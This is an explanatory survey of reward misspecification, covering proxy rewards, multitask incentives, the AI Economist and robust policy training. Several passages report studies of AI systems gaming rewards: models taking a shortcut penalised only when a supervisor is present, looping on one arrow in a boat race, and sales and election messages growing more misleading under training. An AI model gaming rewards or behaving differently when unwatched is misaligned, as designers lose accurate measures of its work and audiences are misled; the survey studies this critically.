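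In the logarithmic example, a robot that starts at (2, 8) should have x as its proxy, because the true reward has a sensitivity of 0.5 to x and only 0.125 to y. By (5, 5) the true reward has risen from 2.77 to 3.22 and the two sensitivities are equal, so the person should stop the robot. If the next inspection comes only after x has passed 8, the true reward will be lower than it was at the start.

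Combining the two remedies works better than using either alone. At each inspection, the person names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades only between those two, holding the rest fixed. This process converges to the best possible state if the true reward is concave (has diminishing returns) and the resource constraint is convex.

Interactive remedies need a robot that does not resist correction and a person who can judge how much a change in each attribute matters as conditions shift. That judgement is hard to make when the omitted attribute is somebody else's welfare. For example, a platform that cannot see owners' costs will struggle to tell when those costs have become urgent.

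### Strong incentives and unmeasured work

Economists have studied a similar problem in how people are paid. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills, but not curiosity or creative thinking. A larger bonus makes a teacher spend more time on the tested skills and less on everything else.

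When the measurement is exact, their formula for the best bonus reduces to B₁ − kB₂, where B₁ is the value of an extra hour on tested skills, B₂ is the value of an hour on untested ones, and k is the hours of untested teaching that each extra tested hour displaces. Suppose a tested hour is worth $10 and an untested hour $15. If each tested hour displaces half an hour of other teaching, the best bonus is $2.50. If it displaces 40 minutes, the best bonus is zero, even though the tests are perfectly accurate and the skills they measure are worth having. If the two kinds of teaching reinforce each other, k is negative and the bonus should exceed $10.

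Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus. In their example, a client can measure how fast a builder works but not how carefully. If the job is worthless without care, a bonus for speed does more harm than good. They suggest this is one reason home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive.

The result assumes that the builder is willing to do some work for a fixed wage and to divide it as the client asks. A system that only maximises its proxy has no reason to do either. Halving the reward for x in the logarithmic example would change nothing, because more x would still score higher. Weaker incentives help only if something else influences the system's behaviour. In a language model, that can be the behaviour it learned before reward training, and developers often penalise a model for moving too far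 from it.

Another solution is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure ones to another, so that strong incentives on the measured tasks don't draw effort away from the rest. The car platform's slider divided the work in a similar way, with software forecasting demand and owners adjusting for their own costs.

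Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to reward hacking, where an AI system gets a high score without doing what the designer wanted. In their model, good work has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the system has limited effort to divide among them. The system responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the designer's real aims. They prove that it never puts more effort than it should into the unevaluated dimensions, and usually puts in less. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural outcome and not a correctable bug.

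The proof shows that some distortion is inevitable, but it may be small. Suppose two equally valuable qualities share 10 units of effort, and each yields the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split gives a total of 4.47. If the evaluation covers only the first quality, at its proper weight, and the system gives equal weight to the evaluation and the true total, it will split its effort 8 to 2. The total then falls to 4.24, a loss of 5 percent. Even a system that ignored the second quality would lose only 29 percent.

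Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation falls behind as systems gain tools, because any two tools can fail in combination. If every pair interacts and engineers can run five checks per tool, a system with 10 tools needs 55 checks and gets 50, while a system with 100 tools needs 5,050 and gets 500. Their claim that a single overall score would not help, since it covers only one dimension, is weak. The true reward is also a single number, and an overall score can work well if it falls whenever something important gets worse.

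### How much a designer would have to specify

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers proxies that omit an attribute. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is more general and sets a minimum on how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe. Its results apply to rewards that depend only on the outcome, not on how the system achieved it.

The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two systems that have no information about what the designer wants. The first also has no information about the world, such as a humanoid robot that falls over and lies there because its controller is an untrained neural network. The second is extremely capable and has extensive information about the world, but it maximises an arbitrary reward, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody would want. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between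 the performance of these two systems, so the fallen robot is useless but not catastrophic.

To stay above the threshold, a fully capable system needs a proxy with at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. D measures how far the threshold lies above the results of pursuing an arbitrary reward. Formally, it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. p is the chance, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. A smaller p requires more information because any one good outcome the designer describes may be impossible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the designer needs a list of roughly a million good ones.

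This minimum can be small. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary reward yields 0.01 after the paper's allowance for variation, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than a third of a megabyte. The paper gets prohibitive amounts by considering a coding agent whose outcomes are entire histories of prompts, data and logs. Describing one such history might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them.

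The most important assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so a system that learned one blackout is bad would learn nothing about the next. People's preferences are much more regular than that, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. An extension of the theorem sorts outcomes into groups and lets the system generalise perfectly within each group. The paper argues that p would stay small because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is doubtful for broad groups. A power grid's operator may be unable to produce one exact sequence of log entries, but can nearly always find some way to keep the power on. For a group that broad, p is close to 1 and the minimum shrinks to about D.

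The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the system learns about its environment, and that the system then finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. If the designer can keep revising the proxy, or the system can ask for more information, the theorem does not apply.

A second theorem, Goldilocks' Law, covers weaker optimisation, in which a system balances the proxy reward against staying close to a safe starting policy. Given any amount of information about the true reward, however small, some proxy and some degree of optimisation will beat the best policy chosen without that information. This requires that starting policies which look equally good sometimes differ in their real merits. The logarithmic example is similar, since a robot that starts at (1, 9) does a lot of good if it stops near (5, 5). The theorem proves that a good stopping point exists, but the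 designer still has to find it, and the gain may be small.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy have since changed their definition of catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) compares a system's performance with two reference points. The upper one is the value of not deploying the system, and the lower one is the value of a course of events unrelated to people's preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, that might mean random blocks replacing a city that a player has spent months building. The degree of catastrophe is how far the system's performance falls from the upper point towards the lower, as a fraction of the distance between them. In a small grid example, the upper value is 7.8 and the lower is 0, so a system that scores 3.9 has gone halfway to undoing everything of value.

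The new upper reference point is easier to use because a company can compare a pricing system with the business it had before. It also separates catastrophe from ordinary damage, such as a robot knocking over a vase. But defining catastrophe this way does not make it more likely that capable systems will perform so badly.

### What recent experiments found

Alexander Pan and colleagues mapped the effects of misspecified rewards in 2022, before the current generation of language-model agents. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested newer systems on text versions of small grid games. Each game has an observed reward, the proxy, and a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. In one game, the observed reward penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always counts it as a violation.

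Four models were first tested without further training, for 100 episodes each. In the supervisor game, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. In a game about watering tomatoes, where a player can make dry plants look watered, it averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden one.

Some of these gaps may reflect confusion rather than deliberate exploitation, because the prompts did not describe the goal or the rewards. In a boat-racing game, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0. A model can also score well by accident, as one did in a game about accepting shutdown when it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

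Çağatan and Zhao then trained models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored near the bottom on both the observed and hidden rewards, with no comparable gap. In the supervisor game, the smaller models learned to take the shortcut, and their hidden reward stayed near zero. Training substantially improved the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden reward, which reached about 25, but its observed reward reached about 40, leaving a gap of about 15. That model's run stopped before training fully settled.

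In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned about 22 in observed reward and almost nothing in hidden reward. A larger, untrained model completed laps and earned 24 in observed reward and 48 in hidden reward. Completing laps therefore scored at least as well on the observed reward, but the trained models found the back-and-forth strategy first and stopped exploring alternatives.

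Çağatan and Zhao tried several fixes that failed. They gave credit for individual steps, urged the models to explore, and let them see ten previous moves instead of two. They also rewarded more varied outputs, but a small reward had no useful effect and a large one produced incoherent text.

Greater capability can also make exploitation possible. According to *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), reward hacking in one coding environment appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that, when probed directly, could predict what the evaluator would accept and identify how to exploit it.

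In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would win over an audience of twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini. The audience chose between pairs of messages, and training reinforced the winners. In the version described below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The proxy, audience approval, did not measure whether the messages were true. GPT-4o separately checked them for misrepresentation or disinformation.

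| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

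Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, and nearly tripled in one. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales. Truth and popularity are not traded off within a fixed budget the way x and y are, so an omitted quality can sometimes improve along with the proxy, or get worse for no benefit.

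El and Zou also tested whether the gains depended on the simulated audience by showing people pairs of Llama's product descriptions, one written before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), almost exactly its success rate with simulated customers.

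## Policies trained on simulated agents with the wrong rewards

Designers of taxes and prices often have to train a system on simulated workers or sellers, because trying out policies on real ones is slow and can hurt them. The sales pitches that El and Zou's models learned to write for a simulated audience worked about as well on real people, but designers cannot count on the same result for taxes and prices. The car platform that trained on simulated owners who would accept any price ended up with no rentals at all, and a much smaller error can be just as damaging.

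### A bonus that is slightly too small

Suppose a leader wants an agent to do a task that is worth 10 to the leader. The leader assumes that the agent will accept any bonus of at least 4, the amount that would just make up for its time and effort. The leader therefore offers 4 and expects to keep 6. If the agent actually needs 4.5, it declines and the leader gets nothing. The agent would have accepted a bonus of 5, which would have left the leader with 5.

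The leader lost everything from an error of 0.5 because the best bonus is right at the point where the agent stops accepting. A leader that maximises its own payoff offers just enough for the agent to accept, since anything more looks wasteful. The car platform would have the same problem if it set its price just over 30 and some owners turned out to have a cost of 33.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a related problem for governments. People adjust to policy, so their behaviour under one policy can be a poor guide to their behaviour under another. Suppose a government taxes all income at 30 percent, and its records show a builder earning a steady 150 a year. It considers cutting the rate to 10 percent on income above 200. Going by the records, the cut would not affect this builder. But the builder could now earn 50 one year and 250 the next, and pay 80 over the two years instead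 of 90. The records contain no sign of this because shifting income between years saved nothing under the old tax.

One response to Lucas's critique is to model what people want and work out how they would behave under each policy. The forecast then depends on getting their preferences right.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) used reinforcement learning to train an income tax policy in a simulated economy. Four workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses. A house earns the least skilled worker 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. A tax planner, which also learns, sets the rates for seven income brackets ten times in each run and shares the revenue equally among the workers. It can observe incomes and trades, but not the workers' skills or utilities.

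Each worker's utility is

u = (x^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − l

where x is the worker's coins after tax and l is the labour done so far. The parameter η (eta) sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists call it risk aversion, because a person who gains less and less from each extra coin will turn down a fair bet. In this simulation it also affects how hard people work. One more coin adds about x^(−η) to utility, so for a worker with 100 coins it adds 0.35 if η is 0.23 and 0.29 if η is 0.27. That small change in η reduces the reward for work by about 17 percent, much as an extra tax would.

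The planner's reward is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything. If three workers have 100 coins each and the fourth has 300, productivity is 600, equality is 0.67 and the reward is 400. A tax that left each worker with 120 coins would reduce productivity to 480 but raise equality to 1, so the reward would rise to 480.

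This score leaves out labour, which makes it a proxy with a missing attribute, as described in the previous section. The planner is therefore not directly rewarded for sparing workers effort, although it must still account for them working less when taxes are high.

The workers and the planner learn together, because a planner trained against workers with fixed habits would never learn how workers respond to taxes. Zheng and colleagues begin training without taxes, then gradually raise the maximum rate from 10 to 100 percent, because workers struggle to learn anything useful while an untrained planner sets high taxes at random.

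The strongest rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate at each income level to (1 − G) / (1 − G + ae), where G is the weight that society gives to people above that income, a depends on how incomes are distributed, and e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly incomes respond when people keep more of what they earn. With G at 0.5 and a at 1.5, the tax rate is 28 percent if the elasticity is 0.87 and 10 percent if it is 3.

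The learned taxes scored 16 percent higher than those set by the Saez formula. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47 percent and lowered productivity by 11 percent.

A fuller paper with the same main title, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), made the comparison harder for the learned taxes by giving the Saez formula whichever elasticity worked best. The learned taxes still scored 12 percent higher with four workers and 8.6 percent higher with ten. A standard regression on the simulated incomes estimated the elasticity at 0.87, but the formula did best with a value of about 3. Much of the mismatch came from trade, because the formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. When the planner raised a tax that only the best builder paid, the builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorest workers' incomes fell too.

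In the 2021 paper, Zheng and colleagues state that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the workers adapt to each tax. They have a good case as far as behaviour goes, since the simulated workers learned on their own to save tax by alternating high and low incomes, like the builder above. But they adapted to maximise a utility function that the researchers had chosen. If real taxpayers have a different η, the simulation will predict the wrong response however well its workers learn.

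### Tests with people

Zheng and colleagues also tested their taxes on people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute versions of the game under different tax systems. The researchers removed trading because they could not make a usable interface for it, and divided the income brackets by three because people earned less than the simulated workers. The learned schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. On a second measure, which counts labour and gives more weight to poorer players, it beat all three alternatives.

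It is encouraging that a policy from a simulation worked at all on people, who behaved quite differently from the simulated workers, for example by often blocking each other's way to resources. But the experiment could not test whether the assumed utility function was right, because the researchers paid each player a bonus proportional to that same function. The rules charged players for the labour of building each house, even if building it took them no effort. Outside the game, people have their own feelings about work and money.

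Zheng and colleagues also excluded 14 of the 125 games from their analysis because the players in each game together earned fewer than 1,000 coins. They used this rule because connection problems had spoiled some games, but it could also have removed games in which a tax discouraged people from working, which is part of what the experiment was meant to measure.

The AI Economist has never been used to set real taxes. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they did not endorse its tax schedule for the real economy, and in 2021 that the results were not ready for use as policy.

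### Preparing for the worst plausible response

Two members of the AI Economist team, Stephan Zheng and Alexander Trott, then worked with Eric Zhao and Caiming Xiong to study what happens when the simulated taxpayers have the wrong rewards. They first circulated the work as *ERMAS* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2021). The revised version, published in 2023, is the paper with the example of taxpayers deciding whether to work and report income.

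In the published version, Zhao and colleagues write the leader's problem as

max over x₀ of min over x in X(x₀) of u₀(x₀, x)

Here x₀ is the leader's policy, x is the other agents' behaviour and u₀ is the leader's payoff. X(x₀) is the set of responses the leader considers possible. For each policy, the leader finds the response in this set that would give it the lowest payoff, then chooses the policy for which that lowest payoff is highest.

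An appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper illustrates the idea with a small game. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Agent chooses L | Agent chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses T | 100, 100 | 50, 99 |
| Leader chooses B | 99, 100 | 99, 99 |

The agent prefers L by a single point. A leader that relies on this will choose T and expect 100. If the agent's payoffs differ from the leader's estimates by slightly more than half a point each, the agent may choose R, which gives the leader only 50. Choosing B guarantees the leader 99. T has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of R is below 2 percent.

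Preparing for the worst case sometimes sacrifices more of the leader's average earnings. Suppose that in the bonus example 99 agents in 100 have a cost of 4.5 and one has a cost of 9. A leader who prepares for the worst case pays 9 and keeps 1 every time, while a leader who offers a bonus of 4.5 earns about 5.4 on average. Whether the worst-case approach is sensible depends on which responses it considers.

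### From an error in rewards to an approximate equilibrium

This set is hard to build by listing every reward function the agents might have and working out how they would behave under each. Even in a simple game on a four-by-four grid, Zhao and colleagues counted 2,304 separate reward values that could be wrong. Changing them at random covered too few of the possibilities to help.

They instead search over all patterns of behaviour in which no agent could gain more than ε (epsilon) by changing its own behaviour alone. Agents may coordinate through shared information, as drivers do with traffic lights. These patterns are called approximate coarse correlated equilibria.

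A short calculation connects the two. Let u be the payoff that the leader assumes an agent has and v the payoff it really has, and suppose the two never differ by more than γ (gamma). Suppose also that the real agents have settled, so that none can raise v by changing its own behaviour. Write "stay" for what an agent is doing and "change" for any alternative. Then

u(stay) ≥ v(stay) − γ ≥ v(change) − γ ≥ u(change) − 2γ

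The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the agent has settled. By the leader's estimates, the agent could gain at most 2γ by changing its behaviour. The real behaviour is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the simulated game, with ε equal to 2γ. A policy that does well against all such equilibria will do well against the real agents, provided the errors stay within γ.

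The factor of 2 appears because the leader can be wrong about both options. Suppose γ is 0.5 in the bonus example. The task may cost the agent 4.5 instead of the assumed 4, and the agent's free time may be worth 0.5 more than the leader assumed. The agent would then need a bonus of 5, which is 4 plus twice 0.5.

Proposition 1 in Zhao and colleagues' published paper sets ε to the largest of three terms. The term for errors in rewards is γ, and the term for agents that fail to maximise their own reward is twice the amount by which they fall short. The calculation above instead gives 2γ for errors in rewards. It doesn't double the shortfall, because an agent that falls short by some amount is by definition in an approximate equilibrium with ε equal to that amount.

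The proof in the appendix mostly agrees with the calculation. It subtracts the error from one side of the inequality and adds it to the other, which gives 2γ, and it equates an approximate equilibrium with reward errors of up to ε/2. But its last sentence repeats the printed version. The two factors seem to have been swapped.

The proposition also covers agents with any combination of these faults, but their effects then add up, so the largest term alone is not enough. If an agent's rewards are off by up to γ and it also falls short of its own best by up to δ, the total is 2γ + δ.

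For agents that plan ahead, the third term is the largest possible payoff divided by 1 minus the agent's discount factor (the value it gives to a payoff one period later, as a fraction of the same payoff now). If the discount factor is 0.5 or more, the term is at least twice the largest payoff. No agent could gain more than that by changing its behaviour, so the set includes every possible behaviour and the leader learns nothing from it.

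These slips do not affect the experiments, because Zhao and colleagues chose ε by trial and error. But a designer who estimated the error in the agents' rewards and took ε from the printed formula would get a policy that is safe only against errors up to half as large as intended.

### How the training works

Finding the worst equilibrium is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every case. Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem becomes manageable in "smooth" games, which limit how much damage selfish behaviour can do overall. In one family of traffic-like games, their method finds an approximate equilibrium that is, by one measure, at least 40 percent as harmful to the leader as the worst one, less a small error.

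That method is too slow for an economy like the AI Economist's, so the experiments use a simpler one without the guarantee. It repeats four steps:

1. Estimate how much each agent could gain, by its own assumed reward, if it changed its behaviour alone.
2. Adjust a weight, λ (lambda), for each agent. If the gain is more than ε, raise λ, and if it is less, lower λ.
3. Train each agent on (λ × its own reward − the leader's reward) / (1 + λ).
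4. Train the leader against these agents.

When λ is 1, harming the leader counts as much as the agent's own reward. At 20, the starting value in the tax experiment, the agent's own reward gets about 95 percent of the weight. Adjusting λ lets agents harm the leader only as far as they can without giving up much of their own reward. In a two-player test, Zhao and colleagues found that with a larger ε, agents harmed the leader more and sacrificed more of their own reward. When λ was fixed, the agents never reached some of the most harmful equilibria.

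The published pseudocode subtracts where step 2 adds, which would encourage an agent to do more harm when it had already gone too far. The experiments also use negative values of ε, such as −30, although the most an agent could gain by changing is never negative. These values therefore cannot be converted into the size of reward error that a trained policy should withstand.

### Results in matrix games

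In their first full test, Zhao and colleagues trained a leader in a game with three other agents and randomly generated payoffs. They then replaced those agents with new ones. Some of the new agents had the original rewards. Others were hostile and subtracted Q times the leader's payoff from their own. Others were risk-averse and valued high payoffs less, to a degree set by η. The table gives the leader's average reward.

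| Leader trained against | Original | Hostile, Q = 0.25 | Hostile, Q = 1 | Risk-averse, η = 0.05 | Risk-averse, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agents | 104 | −6 | −232 | 383 | 352 |
| Hostile, Q = 0.25 | 143 | 65 | −191 | 236 | 292 |
| Hostile, Q = 1 | 131 | −23 | −47 | 286 | 290 |
| Risk-averse, η = 0.05 | −20 | −112 | −222 | 404 | 464 |
| Risk-averse, η = 0.2 | −53 | −150 | −283 | 465 | 358 |
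| Worst case, ε = −10 | 227 | 49 | −137 | 265 | 292 |
| Worst case, ε = 50 | 221 | 48 | −53 | 460 | 481 |

With ε at 50, the worst-case method comes first or close to it in every column. Zhao and colleagues describe it as within a standard error of the best result for all types of agent, and the figures support this. With ε at −10, the same method falls far behind against risk-averse agents, so its performance depends heavily on the choice of ε.

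The risk-averse columns are the more convincing test, because the method has nothing specific to risk aversion and still matched or beat leaders that had trained on risk-averse agents. Its success with agents that want to hurt the leader is less surprising, since they closely resemble the ones it trains against.

The results are noisy, however. Against the original agents, the worst-case leader scored 221 and the ordinary one 104, but their standard errors are about 81 and 51, so chance could explain the gap. Zhao and colleagues also trained 20 leaders with each method and kept only the better half of the results.

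### Results for taxes

The tax experiment used the AI Economist's simulation. The original workers had an η of 0.23. Zhao and colleagues tested each tax policy on workers who had learned from scratch with a different η, or with a higher α, a setting that makes behaviour more random during training. The table shows equality times productivity, with standard errors. The last column gives the score of an AI Economist trained on the same kind of workers as in the test.

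| Workers in the test | No taxes | US federal rates, 2018 | Saez formula | Worst-case training | AI Economist, original | AI Economist, trained on these workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (η = 0.23) | 326 ± 1 | 335 ± 8 | 381 ± 1 | 375 ± 9 | 386 ± 2 | 386 ± 2 |
| η = 0.11 | 527 ± 2 | 637 ± 5 | 597 ± 3 | 646 ± 6 | 628 ± 5 | 683 ± 7 |
| η = 0.19 | 427 ± 1 | 497 ± 2 | 487 ± 4 | 514 ± 12 | 515 ± 1 | 543 ± 6 |
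| η = 0.27 | 162 ± 1 | 150 ± 2 | 189 ± 1 | 164 ± 9 | 123 ± 13 | 137 ± 10 |
| α = 0.25 | 248 ± 2 | 270 ± 1 | 265 ± 0 | 266 ± 2 | 267 ± 0 | 263 ± 0 |
| α = 2.5 | 112 ± 0 | 121 ± 0 | 127 ± 0 | 131 ± 2 | 129 ± 1 | 135 ± 1 |

Comparing policies makes sense only within a row, because workers with a low η gain more from each coin and so work harder under any tax. This is why even the score without taxes is 527 when η is 0.11. Every policy scores much lower when η is 0.27, and a fall from 386 to 123 down a column mostly reflects workers being less willing to work.

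The original AI Economist still compares badly with the alternatives in that row. It has the highest score of all with the workers it was trained on, but when η changes by 0.04, to 0.27, it scores 123, compared with 162 for leaving workers untaxed and 189 for the Saez formula.

Worst-case training scores 164 in that row, a third better than the original AI Economist but no better than having no taxes, given the standard error of 9. The method is roughly within a standard error of the best policy only for the original workers, though Zhao and colleagues again say in the table's caption that this holds for all types of worker. It trails the best policy by 37 points when η is 0.11, 29 when it is 0.19 and 25 when it is 0.27, all well outside the standard errors. It also trails by 4 points in both of the rows with more random workers, where the standard errors are only 1 or 2.

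Some of those winning policies had an advantage because they were trained on the same workers used in the test. The original AI Economist is a fairer comparison, since it trained on the same workers as the worst-case method. Worst-case training does much better than the original when η is 0.27 and somewhat better when η is 0.11. The two are nearly level elsewhere, except that worst-case training scores 11 points lower with the original workers, a reasonable loss in exchange for protection against a bad failure.

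The Saez formula protects about as well as worst-case training. At worst, it falls 12.6 percent short of the best policy in a row, compared with 13.2 percent for worst-case training and 35 percent for the original AI Economist. Worst-case training beats the formula in four of the six rows, though by only a single point in one of them. The formula may do well because it uses incomes and an estimated elasticity, so nobody has to specify the workers' utility.

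The 15 percent welfare gain in the abstract matches the difference between worst-case training (375) and no taxes (326) for the original workers. At an η of 0.27, the same comparison gives a gain of 1 percent.

### How far wrong rewards explain the failure

Wrong rewards are only part of the problem. Training an AI Economist on workers with the right rewards works when η is 0.11, where it scores 683 compared with 628 for the original. When η is 0.19, the same change raises the score only from 515 to 543.

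But at 0.27, a policy trained on exactly those workers scores only 137. That is 14 points above the original AI Economist, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 52 points below the Saez formula. Setting every rate to zero would have scored 162, so training failed to find even this easy improvement. Correcting the workers' rewards closes at most about a fifth of the gap between the original AI Economist and the Saez formula.

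A likely reason is that learning works poorly with such workers. In the 2021 paper on the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues warn that high labour costs and taxes early in training can discourage simulated workers from learning at all. Workers with an η of 0.27 get less utility from each coin, so they may stop learning more easily. The planner would then be learning its tax policy from workers who had never learned to earn an income.

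*ERMAS* and its successor both assume that trained agents end up near an equilibrium. *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (2024) notes that recent work on learning in simulated economies has paid little attention to whether this assumption holds. The paper combines reinforcement learning with a method that builds up a collection of strategies for each agent and looks for an approximate equilibrium among them. Such a check would help show whether the low scores at an η of 0.27 come from the taxes or from half-trained workers.

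How Zhao and colleagues selected their results adds to the doubt. They trained nine policies with each method and dropped the bottom six evaluation runs because some runs never stabilized. Bad outcomes are the ones that matter in research on robustness, and dropping them probably makes the standard errors too small. For their own method, they chose the nine policies from fifteen candidates based on results on workers with an η of 0.27, and picked ε the same way. This gave their method an advantage on those workers that its rivals lacked, but it still lost to the Saez formula there.

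The two versions of the research also report conflicting results. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that the ordinary AI Economist failed to beat the Saez formula when η was below 0.22 or above 0.28. In the published table, it beats the formula at 0.11 and 0.19 and loses at 0.27. In the earlier paper, worst-case training also outperforms ordinary training even with the original workers, whereas in the later one it does slightly worse. Both versions support the conclusion that a learned tax can be fragile, but neither establishes when it will fail or that worst-case training reliably prevents failure.

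### Adversarial training in larger simulators

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up to the AI Economist, lists several ways to make learned policies more robust. They include altering the agents' reward functions during training and randomly varying other features of the simulation, which can also differ from those of a real economy.

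*Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studied such differences in a simulator with households, firms, a central bank and a government. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced policies that became noticeably less effective after small changes to the model. The researchers then tried several kinds of adversarial training, in which the policy learns while an opponent makes its task harder. The resulting policies withstood both the changes they had trained on and other types of change.

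The second finding matters more, because a designer who knew exactly how the simulator was wrong would correct it. It also goes beyond the tax experiment of Zhao and colleagues, which varied only the workers' risk aversion and randomness. But the unfamiliar changes were still changes to a simulator. If real households care about something the model leaves out, such as whether a tax seems fair, adjusting the model's existing settings will not prepare a policy for their reaction.

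Other researchers have worked on the simulator itself. Evans, Zeng and colleagues treat fitting a simulation and designing a policy as versions of the same leader-and-follower problem, in which an outer system adjusts the environment while the agents inside it learn to respond. Their framework, ADAGE, lets a designer use the same tools for both.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in general rather than economics, argues against judging a simulator by its average accuracy, because powerful optimisers find and exploit small errors. The paper instead trains the simulator against a policy that looks for its weaknesses. In the bonus example, a simulator that puts the agent's cost at 4 instead of 4.5 correctly predicts the agent's answer for every bonus between 0 and 10 except those from 4 up to 4.5.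 Its predictions are correct for 95 percent of the range, but a leader that maximises its payoff in the simulator will choose a bonus from the other 5 percent.

An adversary can find where a policy is sensitive to the agents' objectives, but not what those objectives are. Lickel, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposes inferring simulated households' objectives from data, so that others can inspect the assumptions and test how policies rank under them.

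## Inferring what agents want from what they do

Lickel proposes what computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses the usual procedure by starting with behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it.

An inverse method needs a record of what the agent did in each situation. It also needs a model of the environment, including what else the agent could have done and what would have followed. It needs a model of how the agent chooses too, because the same action supports different conclusions about a careful planner than about someone picking at random. The method produces a reward function, or a set of reward functions that fit about equally well.

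*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two uses for an inferred reward function. An engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert can tolerate a wrong reward function if it produces the right movements, but someone who wants to learn a person's preferences needs the reward function to be accurate. A pricing platform needs the preferences because it has to predict how owners will respond to prices and rules they have never faced.

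### From a price to a cost

Suppose a car owner sets the price and charges 65. If demand at price p is 100 − p, the price that maximises the owner's profit is 50 + c/2, where c is the owner's cost. Assuming the owner maximises profit, the platform can infer that c is 30, even though it can't observe the cost directly.

The estimated cost depends on what the owner believes about demand, which may differ from what the platform knows. If the owner expected 110 − p rentals, the best price would be 55 + c/2, and the same price of 65 would imply a cost of 20. For each rental by which the platform misjudges the demand the owner expects at a given price, the estimated cost is wrong by one unit.

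If the owner charges 65 out of habit, the price is no evidence of the cost. The platform could look for habit by waiting for demand to change. If demand rose to 120 − p, a profit-maximising owner with a cost of 30 would raise the price to 75. An owner who stayed at 65 might be following a habit, or might not have noticed the change.

Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices. In revealed preference theory, a person who buys tea when coffee was available at the same price shows that they prefer tea. Structural estimation goes further by specifying a model of how people choose and finding the preferences that make it best fit the data. Huang estimated Airbnb hosts' costs this way. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to sequences of decisions, in which each action affects what the agent can do next.

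### Allowing for mistakes

Real owners do not find the best price every time. A common way to allow for this is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very high, it almost always chooses the best action.

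Suppose an owner picks a price of either 55 or 65 each week, and β is 0.01. If the cost is 30, the profit is 1,125 at a price of 55 and 1,225 at 65. The difference of 100, multiplied by β, is 1, so the odds of choosing 65 are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. If the cost is 10, the profits are 2,025 and 1,925, and the same odds favour 55. If the owner charges 65 in seven of ten weeks, that record is about 55 times as likely with a cost of 30 as with a cost of 10.

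Mistakes can be useful evidence. An owner who always charges 65 shows only that 65 is best, but one who usually charges 65, sometimes 60 and almost never 90 also shows that 90 is worse than 60.

### Several rewards can fit the same behaviour

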